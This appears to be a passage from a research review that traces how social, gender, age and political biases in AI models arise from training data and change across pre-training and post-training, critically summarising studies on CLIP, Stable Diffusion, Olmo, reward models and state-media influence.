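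Men made up 42% of the people and women 35%. The researchers next searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole collection:

Δ = share among crime-related images / share in the collection − 1

In images whose captions contained a crime word, men appeared 57% more often than expected, Black people 51% more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often than expected. A caption with a crime word may be about a victim or a police officer, so these figures do not show that the people pictured were accused of crimes. But a model that learns which pictures go with which words will still learn to associate the overrepresented groups with crime words.

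To see how much of this reaches a model, Girrbach and colleagues turned to gender and to more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word they took the captions that contained it, kept the images showing only men or only women, and calculated the women's share. They compared this with two kinds of model. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are, so its bias for a word c is

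d(c) = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of the similarities

Researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", replacing "sailor" with a different word each time. For each word, they aimed to collect 100 images that each showed one person, and they counted how many showed a woman.

A linear fit to co-occurrence in the training data explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in gender bias between words in CLIP, depending on the test pictures, and 63% and 64% in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The paper's summary is that co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of gender bias in these models. These percentages measure how well the data predict which words lean male or female, and by how much. They do not show what share of the bias attached to a single word, such as "sailor", came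 from the data.

The evidence has two gaps. First, Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the team did not label but expected to resemble LAION-400M. Second, the results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

### The remaining 30–40%

Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from indirect co-occurrence. Suppose captions with the word "florist" accompany men and women equally often but usually mention flowers, which elsewhere appear mostly with women. A model could then associate "florist" with women more strongly than the direct count predicts. Girrbach and colleagues think modeling such links better is the most promising next step.

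When the team fitted curves instead of a straight line, R² rose by only one to three points, so simple curvature explains little beyond what a straight line does. Training could still have more complicated effects that no curve fitted to these data would capture, including amplification by the model itself.

The measurements also contain errors. In a check of 200 images, 17.5% had a person the software missed or an object it marked as a person. CLIP's figure moved from 57% to 71% when only the test pictures changed. Random errors of this kind make a real relationship look weaker, so the true link between data and model may be stronger than 60–70%, and the remainder is not necessarily all bias that the models added.

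### Age and gender

A model that associates an occupation with one gender could be repeating a prejudice or a fact. Women, for example, are scarce among welders both on the web and in workshops. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) looked instead for an association between gender and age, because working women and working men do not differ systematically in age, according to the US census.

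In nearly 1.4 million online images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women looked younger than men. For celebrities, whose real ages are on record, the gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb, 5.4 in Google Images and 3.3 on Wikipedia. Those gaps may accurately reflect an industry that prefers young actresses. But that would not explain the results for sales, where women were older than men in every census year examined but looked younger in Google's pictures. The census comparison is coarse because no data break down each occupation by both age and gender.

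Language models show the same association between being male and being older. In GPT-2 Large, an open OpenAI model trained on web text, the correlation between how male and how old a social category seemed was 0.87 across 3,495 categories. Eight other language models gave similar results.

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They used 16 men's and women's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When it then scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and scores rose more with age for men than for women. Older men received the highest scores, but among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

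The pictures also affect people's beliefs about workers' ages. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants who searched for an occupation and uploaded a picture of a woman guessed that its workers were, on average, 5.5 years younger than participants who uploaded a picture of a man did. Because participants chose their own pictures, this difference alone doesn't show that the pictures changed their guesses, but a comparison with people who had searched for unrelated objects also suggested an effect.

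OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so this comparison is between the model and the web in general. Still, ChatGPT cannot have learned the age gap from accurate information about the workforce, because the workforce has no such gap.

### Political content

Political opinions are harder to count than pronouns, because a text can support a policy without using any particular word. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each of six datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They chose three families of models whose training data do not overlap. Over 90% of the documents in every dataset were neutral, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones.

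To compare opinions, they gave each model 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. An example is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. The models answered each statement 2,160 times in varied wordings. The researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour) for eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For the training data, the score on an issue was

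(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents supporting the policy and O the number opposing it. The last column below gives the correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Training data | Model | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Correlation, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (main pre-training) | Olmo 3 base | 3.84% | 2.17% | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (later pre-training) | Olmo 3 base | 3.06% | 1.85% | 0.91 |
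| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 0.66 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 after example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3 after preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 0.93 |

The average correlation was 0.88. Pythia was the exception. It gave many unusable answers, and its correlation could not be distinguished from zero. Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished versions, which suggests that pre-training set the direction.

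The finding of a left-leaning majority in the data seems solid. The classifier missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones, so it probably understated the gap, and a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also showed a left-leaning majority. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only eight issues, and for Falcon 2 the plausible range runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Most of the datasets and models also lean towards the four policies associated with the left and against economic liberalism and strict migration rules, so almost any pairing of a dataset with a model would produce a high correlation. Ceron and colleagues state that they have not shown that changing the data would change the models, and they do not argue that a corpus should contain equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text.

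### State-controlled media

A government that controls its press also controls a good deal of the text a model learns from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence in six linked studies, five of them about China.

The researchers first compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus, with news articles that the Chinese government had either scripted or distributed through an official study app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with these articles, some 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would remove little of the material.

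To find out whether ChatGPT and Claude had been trained on such articles, the team took 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave the models the first ten words and checked whether they produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases common in CulturaX. They had therefore very probably been trained on this text.

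In the next study, researchers tested for a causal effect by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted articles from state-controlled media also shifted the answers, but less. When the question was whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, while the answer from the version trained on the most scripted news was that China is a democracy. However, the articles were much more concentrated in this experiment than they would be in a commercial training corpus, where their effect is unknown.

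If commercial models do absorb state media, their answers should depend on the language of the question. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. The answers had been translated into one language and were unlabelled. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, and saw no difference on questions about other subjects. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked.

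Chinese writers might be more favourable to China than English-speaking writers are even without state influence, so Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, or models were slightly more favourable in English. This comparison alone proves little, because countries with a controlled press differ from others in many respects. Together with the Llama experiment and the memorised phrases, it is good evidence that state media have affected commercial models, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much.

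### Common causes and secret data

Unlike the Llama experiment, most of these studies report correlations. For example, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that models' stereotype scores tend to rise with the co-occurrence of stereotyped words in their own corpora. This correlation would be expected if the data cause the bias, but it does not prove that they do, because the same society produced the corpus, the judgements of the people who rate answers, and every other corpus that a developer might have used. A prejudice could therefore enter a model through its raters and still match the pre-training text.

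In the political study, the scores of the four pre-training datasets correlated with each other at 0.96 on average. If two datasets correlate at 0.96, and one of them correlates with a model at 0.92, then the other must correlate with that model at 0.77 or more, even if the model wasn't trained on it. A high correlation therefore shows that a model resembles a certain kind of text, but it is weak evidence about which dataset the model's opinions came from.

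A poor match between training data and output can also mislead. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) studied a model trained on notes from an American hospital. Soetan changed the patient's race and gender in 98 sentences from the notes and found 32 significant differences in the model's word probabilities, 21 of which went against the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, but the model rated it less likely for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan concludes that most of the bias arose inside the model.

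That conclusion is too strong. ClinicalBERT was built on BERT, which had already been trained on books and Wikipedia, but Soetan counted only the hospital notes. Soetan also took each patient's race from hospital records, while the model could learn about race only from notes that mention it, which may use different words from the other notes. If the notes and the model were unrelated, about 16 of the 32 differences would disagree by chance.

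Nobody outside the companies that make the most widely used models can compare those models' training data with their output. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 13 developers on what they disclose, found that most reveal little about how they acquire their data or what it contains. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release models for anyone to download, but all three scored in the bottom half. IBM scored 95 out of 100, which shows that a company can disclose far more. Researchers who study the other developers' models have to rely on indirect methods such as the memory test, which can show that a model has seen a text but not how much similar text was in its training data.

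## Studies that follow a model through its stages of training

Researchers can give the same test to checkpoints from many points in a model's training to see when it picked up a bias and whether post-training weakened it. Comparing a corpus with the finished model cannot show either.

### Stereotypes appear early in pre-training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* tests more than 780 checkpoints on StereoSet and on a revised CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs. The checkpoints come from OLMo 2 (the generation before Olmo 3), Pythia (an older open family), and 25 small models that differ only in their training corpora. On both tests, a score of 50% means no overall preference for stereotypes. The table gives CrowS-Pairs scores for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

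| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of the way through pre-training | 54.9% | 59.7% | 34.2% |
| 6.8% of the way through pre-training | 58.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% |
| End of main pre-training | 59.7% | 64.7% | 43.2% |
| Base model, after the shorter second phase | 59.7% | 62.2% | 43.2% |
| After example answers | 59.1% | 64.7% | 41.4% |
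| After preference training | 59.9% | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Finished model | 59.7% | 65.6% | 44.1% |

The overall score rose by 13.6 points during pre-training. About two thirds of the rise came in the first 0.5% of the steps, and nearly nine tenths had come by 6.8%, the point at which the team considers the bias acquired. Post-training then changed the overall score by less than a point.

In the first row of the table, the untrained model preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs, although it had learned nothing about religion. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its choices probably depend on how the software splits each sentence into tokens. For some kinds of bias, then, 50% may not be the right neutral baseline. The religion score more than doubled during training, to 44%, even though 44% looks like a mild preference against stereotypes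 when compared with 50%.

The score rose with the model's command of English. Across checkpoints, the score correlated at 0.89 to 0.96 with the model's skill at predicting the last word of a passage. This correlation alone proves little, since any two quantities that climb quickly and then level off will correlate. So the team also checked whether the model preferred the particular stereotypes in its corpus.

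### Linking each stereotype to the corpus

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures whether two words appear together more often than they would by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v)) ]

P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is how often they occur together. Suppose "nurse" appears in one sentence in 1,000 and "caring" in one in 500. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in one sentence in 500,000. If they appear together eight times as often as that, their PMI is log₂ 8 = 3. If "nurse" and "cold" appear together only twice as often as chance predicts, their PMI is 1. The difference, 2, measures how much more strongly "nurse" is associated with "caring" than with "cold" in the corpus.

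The team calculated this difference for the test sentences, counting words as together if they appeared within 40 words of each other. It then ranked the sentences by this difference and by the model's preference, and correlated the two rankings, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no correlation. From training step 2,000 onward, the correlation was reliably positive on both tests in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in OLMo 2 it largely remained after post-training. It may still be weak, as the paper shows its size only in a plot and doesn't give a number. But the timing fits the cross-entropy argument well, because the models picked up the corpus's stereotypes while they were learning which words generally go together.

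### Random seeds and data recipes

Chance also affects training. A random seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The study compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. Their overall scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the range was far wider, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

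Chance alone could produce a spread that large. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs on physical appearance, so a difference of 14 pairs accounts for all of it. If each model had chosen at random, with a 57% chance of picking the stereotyped sentence in each pair, the standard deviation between models would have been 5.8 points. The actual figure was 5.9. A researcher who compares two models on so few sentences could easily mistake chance for a difference in bias. Developers cannot solve the problem by picking a good seed either, because the seed that came closest to 50% on one test was not the closest on the other.

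The 25 models trained on different corpora each have about a billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. All of them scored above 50% on both tests. Comparing five of them shows the effect of mixing Dolma 1.7, which combines web pages with sources such as Reddit and computer code, with DCLM-Baseline, a collection of filtered web pages.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the mix | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
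|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

Mixing had no consistent effect on StereoSet. The CrowS-Pairs score rose gradually, but only by three points in total, and each score has a margin of error of more than two points. Each recipe also used only one seed, and the ten Pythia models show that changing the seed alone can move the overall score by a point or two.

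Removing Reddit also had mixed results. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of pages that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

One exception is the recipe that kept only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline, as ranked by a filter for educational text. Its CrowS-Pairs score was 52.0%, compared with 59.2% for the whole collection. That gap is larger than the margins of error can explain, though the same filter lowered the StereoSet score by only two points. Ordinary changes of recipe may therefore do little because large web corpora contain much the same stereotypes, while a drastic selection can leave some of them out.

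### What activation patching shows about post-training

A model could change internally while its score stays stable, and activation patching is a way to look for such changes. As a model processes a sentence, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can copy these numbers, damage them and then restore the copied values.

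The team began with pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". It ran the model normally, saved all the activations and measured how much more probable the stereotyped sentence was. Next it added random noise to the numbers for "Italy", which weakened the preference. It then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation, and calculated how much of the preference came back:

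recovery = (L_restored − L_noisy) / (L_clean − L_noisy)

L is the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped sentence and the other one. A recovery of 1 means restoring this single activation brought back everything the noise had removed, and 0 means it brought back nothing. A high value shows that the preference depends on information the activation carries.

To study post-training, the researchers swapped activations between base models and their finished versions, using small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. At the first layer, the other version's activation for the group word worked about as well as the model's own, with recovery differing by at most 0.024. The finished models evidently still represent the groups much as the base models did.

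Post-training had hardly changed the parameters, which makes this result less surprising. The similarity between the parameters before and after was typically 0.987 or higher, on a scale where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The strength of the stereotyped preferences is more informative. It changed by more than chance could easily explain in only three of nine comparisons (three for each family), and all three changes were increases. Preferences for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and preferences for stereotypes about gender grew by 8% in OLMo 2.

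Scrambling the group word with noise removed only 40% to 85% of the base models' average preference for the stereotyped sentence. Some information about the group may have survived the noise, but part of the remaining preference probably has nothing to do with the group. A model may prefer "lazy" to "diligent" simply because "lazy" is the more common word.

### Two models with each other's fine-tuning data

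Checkpoints come from a single course of training, so they can't show what would have happened with different data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran an experiment to find out whether pretraining or finetuning matters more for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that people also make. For example, someone who has just read the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" tends to choose a higher figure than someone who has not. A few of the 32 biases they studied, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, are social.

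The researchers took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each one separately on its own usual set of example answers and on the other model's. They did this with three random seeds, which produced 12 models. For each bias, they subtracted a model's average answer to a neutral question from its answer to a version designed to trigger the bias, then scaled the result to between −1 and 1. This gave each model a list of 32 scores, and the researchers could calculate the distance between any two lists.

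Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, while models with the same example answers were only about 4% closer to each other than to the rest. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of these biases. Models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, using either OLMo's usual examples or the ShareGPT collection, showed the same pattern.

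The direction of this finding is fairly secure, but the groups overlapped heavily, and the controlled experiment had only two base models. OLMo and T5 differ in size and internal design as well as in their corpora, so "pre-training" here covers all the differences between them before fine-tuning. To save computing, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model and cut one collection of examples from 15 million to 350,000. Training the whole model on more data might have had a stronger effect.

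### How Olmo 3's default gender changed

A study of model-written stories reached different results on post-training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write 19,200 stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompt stated the character's gender for half of the stories and left it to the model for the other half. Another language model then classified each character as male, female or neither. When the prompt had stated a gender, the classification matched it 90.5% of the time.

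The researchers compared the odds of a female character (the number of women divided by the number of men), adjusting for occupation, education and temperature.

| Checkpoint | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| After training on checkable rewards | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

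If a base model produced equal numbers of male and female characters, multiplying the odds of a female character by 3.14 would make 76% of the characters women. In nearly all the occupations studied, Olmo 3's base model already produced a higher share of women than the American workforce has. Post-training widened that gap, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

Most of the rise came when the model was trained on example answers, but part of it may be due to a change in prompts. The base model continued the opening of a first-person description, whereas the later checkpoints were told to write a story about someone. The three later checkpoints all received the same prompt, so this difference does not affect the increase from 2.31 to 3.14, but their confidence intervals overlap widely.

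This is hard to explain from the data. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the example answers, and most mentions of the 15 occupations in that data were about men, so a model that copied those mentions would have moved towards male characters. However, neither count isolates the examples most likely to matter, those in which a writer had to invent a character and choose a gender. Thaler and colleagues had found a similar puzzle in an earlier version of OLMo.

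Although female characters became more common, stories about women gained less variety than stories about men. When the prompt stated the gender, post-training increased the variety of content in stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after training on example answers and too small to distinguish from zero at the later stages.

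### Why post-training can seem to do both little and much

One group of researchers found that post-training hardly changes stereotype scores, and another found that it triples the odds of a female character in a story. Both findings can be right, because StereoSet compares two sentences that name the same group and differ only in how they describe it. If post-training makes a model more likely to mention women in general, it raises the probability of both sentences in a pair about women, and the comparison stays the same. The stories measure this general tendency. They also show how a model responds to a request, which post-training is meant to change, while the stereotype tests score ready-made sentences.

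When Gadhia and colleagues plotted each occupation in the stories separately, the male-dominated ones remained the least likely to have female characters at every stage of training. With other factors held equal, the odds that a character was female were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The odds ratios in the table cannot show on their own that the differences between occupations persisted, because the calculation assumes that each stage changes the odds by the same factor for every occupation.

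The mathematics of reward training helps to explain how a level can move while a pattern stays. As Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out, the usual method rewards good answers but penalises a model for straying from where it started. The ideal result is

p_new(y) = p_base(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for an answer y, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If "she" and "he" earn the same reward after "the nurse said that", the 80:20 split from the earlier example survives unchanged. If stories about women earn a bonus d in every occupation, the odds of a woman rise by the same factor, e^(βd), in every occupation. With a factor of 3.14, an occupation with 5% women would rise to 14% and one with 90% to 97%. The average would shift a good deal, but carpenters would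 still be mostly men and secretaries mostly women.

Real training only approximates this formula, and the formula does not apply to training on example answers, where most of Olmo 3's shift occurred. But it does show why a reward can remove a stereotype about occupations only if the reward distinguishes between them.

### Whose judgements preference data holds

Much preference data contains no direct human judgement, although it is often described as a record of what people like. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Drifts* that models often write the answers in widely used collections, and another model then scores them. Such a collection passes on the preferences of the scoring model, which learned from people at an earlier stage. The researchers warn that this can leave out much of the variety in human values.

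The study tested how much each stage of post-training changes the opinions a model expresses. Its 550 questions covered 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and came from prompts written by people in 75 countries. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular points in training, they collected five answers to each question, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. People who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 92%.

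Training on example answers had a quick, strong effect that depended on the examples. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 that is mostly neutral on these topics, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points in the smallest Llama model. The shift was essentially complete within the first 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a machine-written collection that is mostly supportive, left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. The makers of both collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach an opinion on immigration.

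Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two popular collections changed much less. They attribute this to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in tone, length or style. They call the changes "minimal", which fits some topics better than others. With one collection, no position on abortion moved by more than 13 points, but support on climate change rose by 20 points under reinforcement learning and by 27 under a newer method called SimPO.

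To test the explanation, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed answer. When they marked the supportive answers as chosen, direct preference optimization raised the model's support on immigration by 53 points. When they marked the opposed answers as chosen, the same method moved the model only partway toward opposition, because earlier training had made opposed answers unlikely. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model in either case, though weakening the penalty for departing from the starting model allowed larger changes. Preference training can therefore change a model's values, but only if the chosen and rejected answers express different values and the method lets the model move far enough.

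This suggests that developers cannot rely on general preference data to remove social stereotypes. If both answers in a pair make the carpenter a man, for example, a preference for one over the other carries no information about the carpenter's gender.

### Reward models inherit values too

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model that predicts people's choices is the reward model. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, which they train to give each answer a score r. The chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is then assumed to be

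P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the data. It directly constrains only the differences between the scores of answers that appear in the comparisons. The model's scores for everything else therefore depend on how it generalises, which depends partly on what it learned in pre-training.

Christian and colleagues found clear signs that reward models inherit biases from the pre-trained models they are built on. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in the models' vocabularies as a possible answer. In an earlier study, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had scored forms of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama had favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Over 27 positive versions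 of the question, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed over 27 negative versions, such as those about the worst thing ever, which is consistent with the same preferences. The same difference was already present in the word probabilities of the two pre-trained models.

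The researchers then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000, it mostly disappeared. But a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after about 100,000 comparisons. Two published reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

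Although a preference for "freedom" over "love" is not a prejudice against anyone, the finding matters for social bias because it shows another way a base model's values can carry over. The base model appears explicitly in the formula for reward training as p_base, but its values can also enter through the reward r. A developer who penalises a model less for straying from its base would weaken only the first influence.

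Reward models can also score dialects unequally. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) compared texts in Standard American English with versions of the same texts in other dialects, including African American Vernacular English. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in the African American versions than to words found only in the standard ones. In full reasoning problems, however, they sometimes penalised the dialect, depending on the model and the task. A reward model's scores for single words therefore do not reliably predict its scores for whole answers, which is a reason for caution about the "love" and "freedom" results.

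Elle also traced the models' lower accuracy on dialect problems through earlier stages. When nine models read the dialect and standard versions one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so the errors do not seem to be explained by software usually splitting dialect spellings into more tokens. Elle also calculated how each text would change a base model's parameters if the model trained on it. The two versions of one problem pushed the parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated texts in standard English did. Elle concludes that the dialect is harder for models to learn from. The result may only show that wording affects these changes more than meaning does, but even then, what a model learns in one dialect might not fully carry over to another. These findings show models serving dialect speakers less well, which is a different problem from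 the prejudice against those speakers that can survive post-training.

### The size of the models

The studies that compare stages of training used models with at most 13 billion parameters. The Olmo 3 stories came from a 7-billion-parameter model, the experiment that swapped fine-tuning data used models of up to 11 billion, and the activation patching used models of up to about 1.5 billion. The companies that build the most capable models do not release their intermediate checkpoints. They may also use far more post-training data, chosen to reduce bias, so the small effects of post-training on stereotype scores may not hold for their products.

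Some evidence about inherited values comes from larger models, though it compares finished models and does not follow one through training. Christian and colleagues measured the preference for "Freedom" or "Love" in Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with up to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom", and the gap generally grew with model size.

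## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can prove that training data caused a bias by training two models in the same way but altering the data for one of them. If the models then differ by more than a change of random seed would produce, the alteration is the cause. Comparing a corpus with a model's output cannot prove this. Waight and colleagues ran such an experiment when they trained Llama 2 on Chinese state news.

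Adding prejudiced sentences to a corpus also changes its length, style and subject matter, and any of these changes might affect a model's bias score. A good experiment therefore includes a control model trained on data with an equally large change that has nothing to do with prejudice, but several experiments on social bias lack this control.

### A thousand stereotypes in Wikipedia

Besides comparing word-counting models with one another, Kabir and colleagues tested the effect of adding stereotypes to the training text. They took about 1.5 million sentences from each of three versions of English Wikipedia and added none, a third or all of 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o. All 1,000 sentences made up only 0.07% of the text. They trained 81 word-counting models and 162 small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The table gives average CrowS-Pairs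 scores.

| Models and training text | No stereotypes added | A third added | All 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting models, 2018 Wikipedia | 41% | 42% | 42% |
| Standard transformers, 2018 Wikipedia | 34% | 44% | 48% |
| Standard transformers, 2020 Wikipedia | 47% | 51% | 47% |
| Standard transformers, 2024 Wikipedia | 45% | 50% | 48% |

The counting models hardly changed, probably because a new sentence affects only the counts of the word sequences in it. A transformer uses the same parameters for many different sentences, so a few examples can affect its predictions for other sentences.

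Across the three Wikipedia versions, the standard transformers' average score rose from 42% to 48% as stereotypes were added, but most of the rise came from the 2018 text. With the 2020 text, the score was the same with the full amount of stereotypes as with none. The choice of Wikipedia version mattered about as much as the stereotypes did, since moving from the 2018 text to the 2020 text raised the score from 34% to 47% with no stereotypes added.

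Nearly all these scores are below 50%, so on this test the stereotypes brought the models closer to neutral. But 50% may be the wrong baseline for such weak models, as with the untrained OLMo 2 model. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a tiny amount of text can shift a small transformer, but weak evidence of how prejudiced the transformer became.

### One biased partner in three

Organisations with private data can train a model together through federated learning. Each organisation trains its own copy and sends only the changes in its parameters to a server, which combines them into a shared model. Zhao, Fang and colleagues, in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), tested what happens when some of the partners have prejudiced data. (They are not the team that studied photographs of cooks.)

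Each shared model had three partners. Clean partners had ordinary instructions and answers, and biased partners had stereotyped answers about gender, race, religion and other attributes. The table shows how far each model's CrowS-Pairs score was from 50, in percentage points, when the server averaged the partners' changes.

| Model | Before training | No biased partners | One of three | Two of three | All three |
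|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 19.7 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 18.9 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Phi 3 (3.8 billion) | 17.0 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 15.5 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.3 |

One biased partner shifted every model's score, but only by two to three points compared with three clean partners. All four models scored worst with just one biased partner, so adding more did not increase the effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a mixture of biased and neutral data gives a model conflicting signals. The scores may also partly reflect style and subject rather than prejudice. The clean and biased answers came from different collections, which probably differ in both, and the experiment did not control for that.

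The paper also states that bias was 5–7% higher when every partner had a mixture of clean and biased data than when the biased data stayed with separate partners. Its tables don't support this for FedAdam, one of the three methods the team tried for combining changes. With FedAdam, the mixed data gave lower scores for every model on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

### Models that learn from their own writing

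Developers now train models on a great deal of text that models wrote, as the Olmo team did. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied whether prejudice passes on in this way, which they call bias inheritance. They had Llama-3.1-8B write professional biographies, mixed these with real ones, and trained the same model on the mixture. The mixing ratio was

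γ = model-written examples / all examples

and it ranged from 0 to 50% of 3,600 examples. Some prompts for the biographies invited stereotypes, while others made no reference to gender.

After this training, Llama recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but the increase was larger for men. When the researchers repeated the process for five rounds, each with half the data written by a model, men's recommended salaries kept rising while women's fell.

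A second task was to name a person's profession from a biography. The model was more accurate for women (roughly 85–87%) than for men (roughly 80–82%). Its accuracy rose slightly for men and fell slightly for women, so the gap narrowed, although Li and colleagues describe it as widening.

The number of men and women in the new data does not explain the salary results. When the prompts did not refer to gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions, including professor and software engineer. Yet the five rounds that widened the pay gap used biographies written from such prompts. The way the biographies described men and women may have mattered more than the number of each.

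GPT-4o-mini changed in the opposite direction. After the team trained it on 89,600 biographies, half of them real and half model-written, it recommended women more often and for higher pay. Women had already received about three quarters of its hiring recommendations. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's post-training had made the model favour women. If so, the training increased a bias that each of the two models already had.

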